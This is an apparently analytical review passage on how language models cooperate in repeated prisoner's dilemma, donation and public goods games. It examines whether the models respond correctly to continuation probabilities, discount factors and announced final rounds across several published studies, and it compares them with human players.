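SODE also tests whether cooperation lasts in a small society. Five copies of one model play each other in pairs, ten rounds per pair, and then the cycle repeats. The copies see anonymous records of earlier cycles but can't recognise a former partner.

Some of the agents have instructions to act as "resilient cooperators". The idea comes from Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier in a game, as backward induction would suggest, but then the trend stopped. About 40 per cent of the players never made a habit of defecting first, even though this lost them points. Mao and colleagues concluded that a minority of this size can keep the selfish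 majority cooperating for most of each game.

SODE sets the share of resilient cooperators at 0, 40 or 100 per cent. These agents are instructed to cooperate by default, treat occasional defections as mistakes, retaliate mildly and briefly, and avoid defecting in the final rounds. The other agents get the ordinary prompt. When two of the five agents were resilient cooperators, ordinary agents running on reasoning models cooperated 9 percentage points more than in a society without any, and first defected 0.6 rounds later. Those running on instruction-tuned models cooperated 10 points less and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier. The gain for reasoning models was again uneven, at 14 points for Qwen, 12 for DeepSeek and 1 for Olmo.

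Jung and colleagues then added the reminder in the society with two resilient cooperators. Qwen's cooperation was higher and more stable from cycle to cycle, and first defections came later. The changes in Llama's behavior were smaller and inconsistent. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the change is uncertain. The reminder's effect on any one agent is also harder to isolate, because when one agent cooperates slightly more, its partners have more cooperation to respond to. In addition, two of the five agents had instructions to act as "long-horizon" partners even without the reminder.

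The researchers also counted cooperative words, such as "cooperate", "trust" and "fair", and defection words, such as "defect", "exploit" and "cheat", in the agents' explanations. With the reminder, Qwen's use of cooperative words rose from 1.76 to 2.09 per 100 words, and its use of defection words rose from 1.49 to 1.55. Llama's use of cooperative words fell from 2.26 to 2.19. These changes are small, and a higher count of cooperative words doesn't necessarily mean that an agent planned to cooperate, because a sentence explaining why cooperating would be foolish also adds to the count.

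The word counts also give little support to the paper's claim that, without resilient cooperators, reasoning models use more defection-related wording than instruction-tuned models. On average, both types used about the same amount, 0.54 and 0.55 words per 100. The instruction-tuned models used more cooperative wording on average, but only because of Gemma, which used 3.18 cooperative words per 100. Llama used 0.08, the fewest of all five models.

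### What the highest total would require

If the reminder made Qwen play for the total score, its choices should have shifted towards those that earn the most against each opponent. We can calculate those choices from the published probabilities.

Take a player who always cooperates against the strong extortioner. Let x be the long-run share of rounds in which the program cooperates. It cooperates with probability 0.692 if it did so in the previous round and 0.538 if it did not, so

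x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), which gives x = 0.538/0.846 ≈ 0.64.

A player who always cooperates earns 3 points when the extortioner cooperates and nothing otherwise, an average of about 1.9 points a round. The extortioner earns about 3.7. The extortioner never cooperates with a player who always defects, so that player earns 1 point a round. Always cooperating is unfair to the player but earns almost twice as many points as always defecting.

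The same method gives expected totals for all four opponents over 30 rounds, including the effect of their opening moves:

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 55 | 30 | 32 |
| Mild extortion | 73 | 30 | 40 |
| Mild generosity | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Strong generosity | 90 | 69 | 90 |
| **Resulting Δreg** | **0** | **0** | **+0.89** |

Tit-for-tat does badly against the extortioners because it responds to their opening defection by defecting. The two sides then take turns defecting until both defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. Yet tit-for-tat has by far the highest Δreg. A player who knew the programs' probabilities could do slightly better than constant cooperation by defecting only in round 30, and its Δreg would also be zero. Δreg therefore measures reciprocity rather than how well a player maximises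 its total, and against extortioners these two goals conflict.

This also changes the meaning of "passive compliance". Because the strong extortioner ties the two players' payoffs together, a model that falls further behind it also earns more. Being exploited is a good reason to object to an outcome, but in these games an exploited model scores higher than the reasoning models, which ended up in mutual defection.

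Qwen's refusal to cooperate with extortioners still does not prove that it ignored the total, because it did not know their probabilities of cooperating. An extortioner opens with a defection and never cooperates after mutual defection, so a player who retaliates soon has a record that looks exactly like a game against someone who always defects. To learn whether the opponent would ever cooperate, the player has to give up a point by cooperating first, with no assurance of a return. A cautious player who wanted the highest total might well decline, especially with only 30 rounds in which to learn.

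Human players also treat the two kinds of program differently. Hilbe and colleagues' participants played 60 rounds without being told the number of rounds or that their opponent was a computer. They cooperated in 67.7 per cent of rounds with the generous programs and 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones, a Δreg of +0.34. Without any reminder, SODE's reasoning models averaged close to that, and Qwen was already well above it. Withholding cooperation cost the participants money. For every 10 percentage points less they cooperated with the strong extortioner, they lost the equivalent of 0.11 points a round and the program lost 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the lower cooperation as a way of punishing unfairness at one's own expense.

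A later analysis of the same data supports that interpretation. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated learners that optimised only their own payoff and learners that also took fairness into account. The selfish learners came to cooperate with both generous and extortionate programs, while the others cooperated less with extortioners. The human participants behaved like the learners that took fairness into account. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time with the strongly generous program and 33 per cent with the strong extortioner.

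People can instead learn to cooperate with an extortioner for the money. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the strong versions of the extortionate and generous programs. They varied the number of rounds (60 or 500) and whether participants knew that they were playing a computer. In the 500-round games with that knowledge, people cooperated in 68 per cent of rounds with the extortioner and 65 per cent with the generous program. In the other three conditions, including the 60-round games with that knowledge, they cooperated clearly more with the generous program.

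The people in the long games with full knowledge would have a Δreg of about −0.04, almost the same as the −0.03 that SODE reports for its instruction-tuned models and treats as a sign of failure. Yet these people had moved closer to the plan that earns the most. Llama and Gemma had not necessarily worked out that plan, since a model can also reach a Δreg near zero by ignoring its partner.

The reminder made Qwen cooperate more with the generous programs, against which reciprocating also earns the highest total. Qwen kept reciprocating even when another strategy would have earned more. Its games with the strong extortioner were close to mutual defection, and it scored about 25 points less than it would have by cooperating steadily.

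## Stating the chance that another round will follow

Unlike a reminder, a stated chance of another round gives a model a number to calculate with. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a model that maximizes only its own points should defect if the continuation probability δ is below 0.5, and may cooperate if it is higher. Several research groups have varied δ to test whether models do this.

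### Tournaments with three stopping probabilities

Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in five-phase evolutionary tournaments that each began with 24 players: two copies of each of two models and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player that moves at random. Every player met every other player once per phase, for a total of 276 matches. After each phase, the program multiplied the number of players using each strategy by the square of the strategy's relative score, which is its average score per move divided by the average over all strategies. A strategy that scored 10 per cent above average grew by about 21 per cent, before rounding to whole players.

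Each prompt included up to 20 past moves of the match, and the model wrote a short rationale before choosing. The older pair of models was Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer pair was Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, from 2025 and 2024. They cooperated at these rates:

| Chance of stopping | δ | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
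| 10% | 0.9 | 63.1% | 80.9% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 47.3% | 80.2% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | – | – | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the last row, the only one below the threshold, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than in any other row. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini recognised that the game was close to a single round and that GPT-4o mini did "the exact opposite".

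The rise in GPT-4o mini's rate may not be a reaction to the stopping probability at all. An average match lasts four rounds when the chance of stopping is 25 per cent, so a quarter of all moves are first moves. At 75 per cent, an average match lasts 1.33 rounds and three quarters of all moves are first moves. A model that opens with cooperation and sometimes retaliates later will have a higher average in short matches, even if it ignores the stated number. Suppose that GPT-4o mini always cooperated in the first round and cooperated in 82.8 per cent of later rounds. Its averages would then be

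0.25 + 0.75 × 0.828 = 0.871 and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.828 = 0.957,

which are exactly the two rates in the table. The model still made a mistake by cooperating at δ = 0.25, but it need not have become more willing to cooperate as the future shrank.

The same arithmetic makes Gemini's result more convincing. Even if all its cooperative moves at 75 per cent were first moves, it would have opened with cooperation in only about 3 per cent of matches. The model hasn't seen the opponent play before its first move, so the stated probability is the most likely cause of this low rate.

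This matters because the opponents changed during the tournaments. In the 75 per cent tournament, 17 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini by the fourth phase. The other seven played suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the partner's last move. GPT-4o mini died out after two phases, so its 95.7 per cent is based on only about 120 decisions. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition once. A second run might have produced a different population, but it would probably not have reversed a fall from 77 to 2 per cent.

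The smaller differences between 10 and 25 per cent are harder to interpret. At 25 per cent, the newer models faced the same mix of opponents in all five phases, because no strategy gained or lost a copy. At 10 per cent, a program that infers its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply grew from two copies to seven. At both probabilities, δ is also high enough that cooperating with tit-for-tat scores more than defecting against it, so in theory cooperation need not fall.

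Gemini 2.5 Flash took less advantage of long expected games than of short ones. In 20 matches against grim trigger with a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each round (δ = 0.9), it cooperated in only 70 per cent of rounds. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have started every breakdown of cooperation, even though steady cooperation earns about twice as much as steady defection.

One of Gemini's rationales suggests how a model can mention the stopping probability without calculating with it. In the fourth round of a match with a 25 per cent chance of stopping after each round, Gemini wrote, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term", and defected. On average, three more rounds would still follow. Gemini also predicted that its opponent would defect, because the opponent had already done so twice. But the opponent was playing generous tit-for-tat, which defects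 only after its partner has defected, so both defections were responses to Gemini's own.

### Fifty answers to each situation

Pal and colleagues avoided the problem of changing opponents by asking each model the same hypothetical questions fifty times. The shares of cooperative answers gave the model's probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after mutual cooperation, after being exploited, after exploiting the partner and after mutual defection. The researchers could then use these probabilities to calculate how the model would score against any opponent.

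The prompts varied the game's expected length with the sentence "After each round the interaction ends with probability", completed by a value of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Five models produced 5,000 answers to these prompts: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The newest model dates from August 2025.

The next table compares the lowest and highest stopping probabilities. Each entry is the number of cooperative answers out of fifty. The paper's appendix gives two sets of figures that disagree for Gemini and GPT-4o, so the second is in brackets where it differs. No model cooperated after being exploited.

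| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After exploiting the partner | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 0 → 0 | 17 → 13 (41 → 28) |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 49 | 50 → 50 | 43 → 9 | 50 → 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 → 10 (49 → 23) | 50 → 44 | 3 → 0 (0 → 0) | 24 → 6 (21 → 3) |

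Across the four stopping probabilities, Claude and Llama kept the same strategy, apart from two stray answers by Llama at 0.1. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation. GPT-4o's answers varied only after mutual defection, and they followed no regular pattern. At the four probabilities, it cooperated 17, 17, 30 and 13 times in one set of figures and 41, 13, 27 and 28 times in the other.

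GPT-5 became less forgiving after a defection, but it still opened with cooperation and continued it, so two copies of GPT-5 would almost always cooperate throughout at every stopping probability. The change would therefore not show in most matches. Pal and colleagues could see it only because they asked about situations that two cooperators never reach. The change is sensible, since forgiveness is riskier when a game has less time left to punish a defector.

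Stating a stopping probability changed Llama's behavior regardless of the probability's value. With the original prompt, which mentioned only "several rounds", Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 after exploiting its partner and 28 times after mutual defection. Both counts fell to zero when the researchers added a stopping probability of 0.01, even though a game with that probability lasts 100 rounds on average, which is no shorter than "several rounds" suggests. GPT-4o became more cooperative after mutual defection, going from never cooperating to cooperating 17 or 41 times.

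The prompt may also have weakened the effect of the higher values. According to the main text, the new sentence replaced the one about "several rounds", but the appendix prints both. If the models saw both, the prompt at 0.5 described a game that had several rounds but would last two on average. The fifty answers can't be used to test the effect of this wording, because they all reply to the same text, and the researchers chose settings that make the output nearly deterministic.

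### Which probabilities can expose a mistake

δ is at least 0.5 for all four stopping probabilities, and steady cooperation can still be an equilibrium at exactly 0.5. A model that never changes its strategy may therefore be playing correctly at every value.

Pal and colleagues calculated that Llama, whose strategy hardly changed, played an equilibrium at all four continuation probabilities. GPT-4o did so at all but 0.5, where any forgiveness makes the punishment too weak. GPT-5 and Gemini adapted in the direction the researchers expected, but neither played an equilibrium at any of the four. Ranking the models by how they adapt would therefore give almost the reverse order of ranking them by whether they play an equilibrium.

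Claude's strategy, Forgiver, isn't an equilibrium at any of these values either, but an opponent who always defects against it gains only 2/(1 + δ) points more than one who always cooperates. At δ = 0.99 the gain is about one point, compared with 300 points from steady cooperation. At δ = 0.5 it is about 1.3 points, compared with 6, and only there does an opponent have a substantial reason to exploit the model.

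The test is stricter below the threshold, where steady mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium. A model that cooperates there is either making a mistake or pursuing something other than its own points. Pal and colleagues included one such case, a single-round game in which the prompt ruled out any further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50, and Llama cooperated all 50 times. Llama had passed the equilibrium test at every stopping probability, but this result suggests that it would have opened with cooperation whatever the probability.

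Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly behave differently when another round is possible than when it isn't. The data don't show whether they would stop cooperating at the right point in between, because the experiment didn't test any value of δ between 0 and 0.5. Payne and Alloui-Cros tested one value in that gap, a 75 per cent chance of the game ending after each round (δ = 0.25), and their two models differed more in that condition than in any other.

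A test also needs different values for different games. Kang derives thresholds for several, including a market in which a seller can pass off poor goods as good ones. An honest seller earns 3 points in every round. A dishonest one earns 4 once, after which the buyer stops buying. Honesty pays if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which gives δ ≥ 0.25.

At δ = 0.35, a model that responds to the incentives could sell goods honestly in this market but should defect in the usual prisoner's dilemma. If a model simply cooperates more when it reads a larger number, there is no reason to expect it to behave differently in the two games. Comparing several games at the same δ would help distinguish these explanations.

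### Random endings against fixed lengths

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) provides the best-matched comparison with people. It tested six models using the design of Pedro Dal Bó's experiment on random and fixed endings. In the random version, the chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the fixed version, the game lasted one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games.

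The prompt closely copied the laboratory instructions. The model was to play a student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who would earn a dollar for every 200 points. For δ = 0.75, the instructions described rolling a four-sided die after each round and ending the match when a 4 came up. Each model played as four of the 24 players, and the program paired players so that no two met in more than one match.

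The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the threshold for δ was (100 − 65)/(100 − 35) ≈ 0.54. The values 0.5 and 0.75 lie on either side of it, which makes them a good test. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| All six models | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
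| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 |
| o1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

People cooperated more with each increase in δ, the chance of another round. The models' average cooperation rate barely changed between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, where theory gives the strongest reason for a rise. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to whether the game may continue, but not to how long it is likely to last.

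Zheng and colleagues base the first half of that conclusion partly on the models' choices when δ = 0. A game with δ = 0 is the same as a single-round game, and people treated the two alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when δ = 0 as in the single-round version. They attribute this difference to wording about the future in the prompt. The two Claude models account for almost all of it, while the other four averaged about 9 per cent cooperation in both versions. Each model made only 32 decisions in the single-round game, although a gap as large as Claude 3.5's, 32 cooperative choices against 12, is unlikely to be chance.

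Leaving out the Claude models changes another result. People cooperated more in games of random length averaging four rounds than in games of exactly four rounds, and so did the models on average. The other four models cooperated less in the random-length games, at about 14 per cent against 18 per cent in the fixed-length ones. GPT-4o's cooperation rose steadily with the fixed number of rounds but not with δ. Perhaps it could use a count of rounds more easily than a probability, though backward induction implies defecting in all the fixed-length games.

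The two reasoning models with low cooperation rates, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, made no clear mistake, because constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ. Zheng and colleagues note that these models did well in the single-round game, where the answer is unambiguous. At δ = 0.75, however, two players who always cooperate would each expect 260 points, while two who always defect would each expect 140. Grim trigger is then worth trying if a player thinks the partner is at least 31 per cent likely to try it too. The two models' near-zero rates may reflect low trust or the kind of one-round calculation that appeared in Qwen's reasoning.

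GPT-4o's cooperation also depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. At δ = 0.5, it opened with cooperation in all fifty of Pal and colleagues' trials but cooperated in fewer than half of its choices in Zheng and colleagues' study. In a single round, it never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' trials but did so in 22 or 31 per cent of cases in Zheng and colleagues' study. The payoffs differed somewhat between the studies. Zheng and colleagues also asked for a reason before each choice and used a setting that makes answers vary more, while Pal and colleagues accepted only a single letter.

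### Discounted rewards and gossip

A discount factor is another way to give the future a numerical weight. With a discount factor of 0.5, a point earned on the next turn counts as half a point now. For a player who maximises expected points, this has the same effect as a 50 per cent chance of another turn. But the prompt describes a game that never ends and asks the model to value later rewards less.

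*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game. In each round, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it posts a public message about what the donor did, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help. Donors and recipients swap roles after each turn.

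A donor gives up 1 point now to receive 5 on its next turn, provided that others reward its good reputation. Helping therefore pays if the discount factor is at least 1/5. Of the three values, only 0.1 is below this threshold. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times with nine agents and stopped after 36 donation decisions. The models donated at these rates:

| Model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
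| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Of all the models in these experiments, the first two, both from 2025, come closest to the theoretical pattern. They almost never donated below the threshold and usually donated above it. GPT-4o mini always donated at 0.1, although each point it gave up could bring back only half a point in present value on its next turn. It also cooperated steadily in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest matches. Many of the other differences are uncertain because the standard errors are as large as 0.25.

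Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives than chat models. Their best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which they tested with and without extended reasoning. It responded to the discount factor in both modes, but without extended reasoning it still donated in 27 per cent of cases when the factor was 0.1. The wider comparison is weaker because they count Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, although their developers released them as models that answer without a long reasoning stage. Kimi's donation rate also rose only gradually with the discount factor.

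DeepSeek's written reflections include a real calculation. At 0.5, it valued cooperation at about 2 and a single defection at about −0.333. The first figure is correct if everyone keeps donating:

−1 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 5 − … = 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2.

The second is also correct if the agent defects once, then resumes donating but never receives anything again. Its losses begin two turns later, so they total −0.25/(1 − 0.25), or −0.333. An agent that defected for good would do slightly better, at zero, but still worse than a cooperator. Qwen's reasoning in the reminder experiment left out the effect of the present move on later rewards.

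The default prompts told DeepSeek how to look for an equilibrium by checking whether departing from the plan for one step would raise the total payoff. When Zhu and colleagues removed this advice at a discount factor of 0.99, DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini still donated every time. The researchers didn't report the same check at 0.1, so it isn't clear whether the models would have refused to donate there without the advice.

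Two control conditions make it unlikely that these models were simply reacting to a high number. With a discount factor of 0.99 but no public messages, DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini never donated. Donors could not earn a reputation in this condition, so a long future gave them no reason to help. When the prompt announced a fixed number of rounds, the same two models donated in at most 2 per cent of cases even with public messages, while GPT-4o mini donated in 96 per cent.

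### Evidence from newer models

Tests published in 2026 don't show newer models responding more reliably to δ. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark whose models include GPT-5.2 from December 2025, found that cooperation between repeated partners was insensitive to δ. As with Llama, whether this is a mistake depends on which side of each game's threshold the values of δ lie. When agents could see information about a partner's past conduct, a lower δ went with more effective cooperation. This is harder to justify, because a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect its reputation.

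*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used a repeated trust game with six values of δ, the chance of another round, from 0.70 to 0.95 (3.3 to 20 expected rounds). Most models scored highest per round at a δ of about 0.925, where cooperation was also near its maximum. Raising δ further helped some models and hurt others. Their decline doesn't necessarily mean that they misunderstood the number, because a higher δ also makes games longer, which leaves more rounds in which cooperation can break down.

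Gao and Raffo varied the prospect of future play in another way, by comparing fixed partners with partners who changed between rounds. A player who won't meet the same partner again has less to gain from cooperating. People's cooperation rate fell from 56.1 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent with changing ones. Among the small models in the study, Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93 to 88 per cent. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

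Gao and Raffo's paper appeared in October 2026, but it didn't vary the stated chance of another round. There seems to be no published test that does so on models released in the second half of 2026. The clearest successes were by Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, all released in 2025.

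## Announcing the last round

Announcing the last round cuts the chance of another round to zero, often after the players have cooperated for some time. Defecting in that round scores more points whatever the partner does, so a model that maximizes only its own points and accounts for the horizon must defect. Researchers can check whether it does without knowing what the model predicts its partner will do. Stated continuation probabilities give a less clear test because the same strategy can be correct at several values of δ.

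The test works only on models that were cooperating beforehand. A model that defects in every round also defects in the last one, even if the number of rounds had no effect on its choices. Researchers also need to run the same game without a known end, to check that the announcement caused the change.

### Ten rounds or at least ten

Pal and colleagues made this comparison by having their five models play whole games against each other instead of answering questions about hypothetical situations. Each prompt listed all earlier moves and points and gave the current round number. One version contained the sentence "The interaction lasts 10 rounds", and the other "The interaction lasts at least 10 rounds". The instructions were otherwise identical, so the comparison doesn't combine the effects of several wording changes. Each model played one game against each of the others and one against a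 copy of itself, for 15 pairings per version.

In the "at least" version, every model cooperated in every round. In the version with exactly ten rounds, four of the models again cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. It earned 32 points against each of the other models, which earned 27 each. When it played its copy, both earned 28, two fewer than if they had cooperated to the end.

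The result is consistent, but the 15 games are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. Each pairing played each version only once, and the researchers chose settings that make the models' answers nearly deterministic.

### Noticing the end, exploiting it and reasoning back from it

To respond fully to a known end, a player needs three abilities. It must notice that the current round is the last, which here meant connecting "Round 10" with the ten rounds mentioned near the top of the prompt. It must exploit the situation by defecting, and it must use backward induction to reason from the last round to the earlier ones.

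GPT-5 showed that it could detect the last round and exploit it. The other four models did not exploit it, and because the prompt forbade explanations, we can't tell whether they detected it. Pal and colleagues conclude that these models do not use backward induction. But the failure in these games is simpler, since defecting in round ten requires no prediction about the partner.

GPT-5's cooperation in round nine, on the other hand, doesn't prove that it couldn't reason backwards from the last round. Let q be the probability that the partner defects unprovoked in round ten. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points if the partner cooperates in round ten and 28 if it defects, for an expected total of 32 − 4q. Defecting from round nine onwards earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, assuming the partner retaliates in round ten. Waiting until round ten to defect is therefore better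 if q is below one half. Only one of GPT-5's five opponents was a copy of itself, so waiting was the better plan against this group. A stricter test would be to tell GPT-5 that its partner will defect in round ten and see whether it then defects in round nine.

The donation game in Zhu and colleagues' study provides better evidence of reasoning backward from the last round. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini almost never donated when the number of rounds was fixed, so they must have refused from early in the game, not just in the last round. But they may have recalled a textbook result instead of deriving it, or relied on the prompt's advice on finding an equilibrium.

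A model can also respond to the type of horizon without responding to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models from 2024 in a ten-round public goods game. Each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. For each token contributed, the contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

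The models contributed more when the prompt described an indefinite game with a stated chance of continuing than when it described a game of known length. But they did not contribute less when the prompt identified the final round. Teo concludes that the models associate a level of cooperation with a type of game and do not base their contributions on where the current round falls in the game. If so, higher contributions in indefinite games are weak evidence of planning, because a model can produce them by responding to a familiar phrase.

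### A matched control for long games

Kang tests whether cooperation depends on expected future rounds by comparing a game with an uncertain end to the same game with a known, fixed end. In the uncertain version, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play 200 guaranteed rounds. After round 200 and each later round, the game continues with a probability of 0.75, which adds three rounds on average. Each combination of game, type of agent and ending has 20 runs.

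Cooperation should be higher with the random ending if the agents cooperate because of later rewards, but equal in both versions if they cooperate only because they have settled into a pattern over a long game. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. Against grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the chance of continuing is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, so a 0.75 chance is enough to support cooperation even in round 200.

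The experiment compares three kinds of agent built on the same model. The first answers directly, with its reasoning switched off. The second predicts the opponent's next move and then chooses its own. In the third, a planning agent, the model names the opponent's likely strategy, and a program simulates later rounds and selects the plan with the highest total.

When the prompt described a cooperative strategy and encouraged the agents to expect it from their opponent, the planning agents kept to the cooperative path in 219 of 220 rounds (99.5 per cent) between rounds 190 and 200. The other two kinds of agent never did. These figures come from games with a random ending. Kang's main text gives no figures for the finite control, so it does not show how much of the planning agents' cooperation depended on the chance of further rounds.

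The control could show little about the two simpler agents anyway, because their cooperation was already at zero. For the planning agents, averaging over eleven rounds would hide much of an effect confined to the end. If they all defected only in round 200, their average cooperation rate would still be about 91 per cent. Comparing round 200 alone would be more informative. But a late defection would not show that Qwen had noticed the end, because the program's simulation stops at the game's final round and would itself favour defecting there.

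### Last rounds across model generations

Newer models do not respond more consistently to a known end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation round by round in games whose prompts included the sentence "You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player". The next table gives the percentage of games in which each model cooperated in the last two rounds:

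| Model | Games | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 30.4 | 0.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, but its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated equally often in both. Among Google's models, the newer one changed more. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated so rarely that its rate could hardly fall, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round nine and in none in round ten. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 made a similar switch and GPT-5 Nano defected throughout. GPT-5 Nano does not represent its generation well, however,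 since the full GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds in Pal and colleagues' games.

The change between rounds nine and ten is more informative than the level in round ten. The larger models in the table (all except GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash) played only against programmed opponents, some of which defect often. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. Its rate of 57 per cent in round ten therefore depends as much on its opponents' moves as on its own willingness to cooperate. The small rise from round nine is a difference of one game.

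The figures also pool ten games, and not all of them clearly test whether a model will cooperate against its own interest in the last round. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games, in which defecting or contributing nothing is best for a player whatever the others do. But in another game, players harvest a shared resource and all get nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. A player who expects the other to take 40 should take no more than 30, even in the last round. Some of the Claude models' restraint could therefore have been self-interested. Pooling doesn't explain why Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in all 61 games.

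The paper compares the Gemini 3 pattern with a theory in which players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. The models' explanations fit this theory to some extent. They often included "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, then shifted to words such as "strategic" and "defect". But a model could produce the same pattern just by identifying the last round and exploiting it, which is the best plan against tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

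### Why a model might cooperate in the last round

People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of known last rounds, according to the same paper, so the recent Claude models are unusual. A model may cooperate there because it fails to use the information, because it prefers fair outcomes, or because training has given it a habit of cooperating in such games. These explanations lead to different predictions:

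| Explanation | If the prompt states plainly that nothing follows | In a single round with a stranger | In its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to use the information | Cooperation falls | The model defects | The end is missing, or the model counts on later rewards |
| Preference for fairness | Cooperation continues | The model cooperates, unless it only repays past cooperation | The model recognises the end and accepts the loss |
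| Habit from training | Cooperation depends on how familiar the wording is | The same | The reasons may have little to do with the payoffs |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' single-round game, although they always cooperated in the last round of a ten-round game whose length they knew, where the same points were at stake. A general preference for fairness towards any partner would not produce this difference. One possible reason is that the single-round prompt explicitly ruled out further interaction, whereas the ten-round prompt left the models to infer this by comparing two numbers. Another is that they were repaying nine rounds of cooperation.

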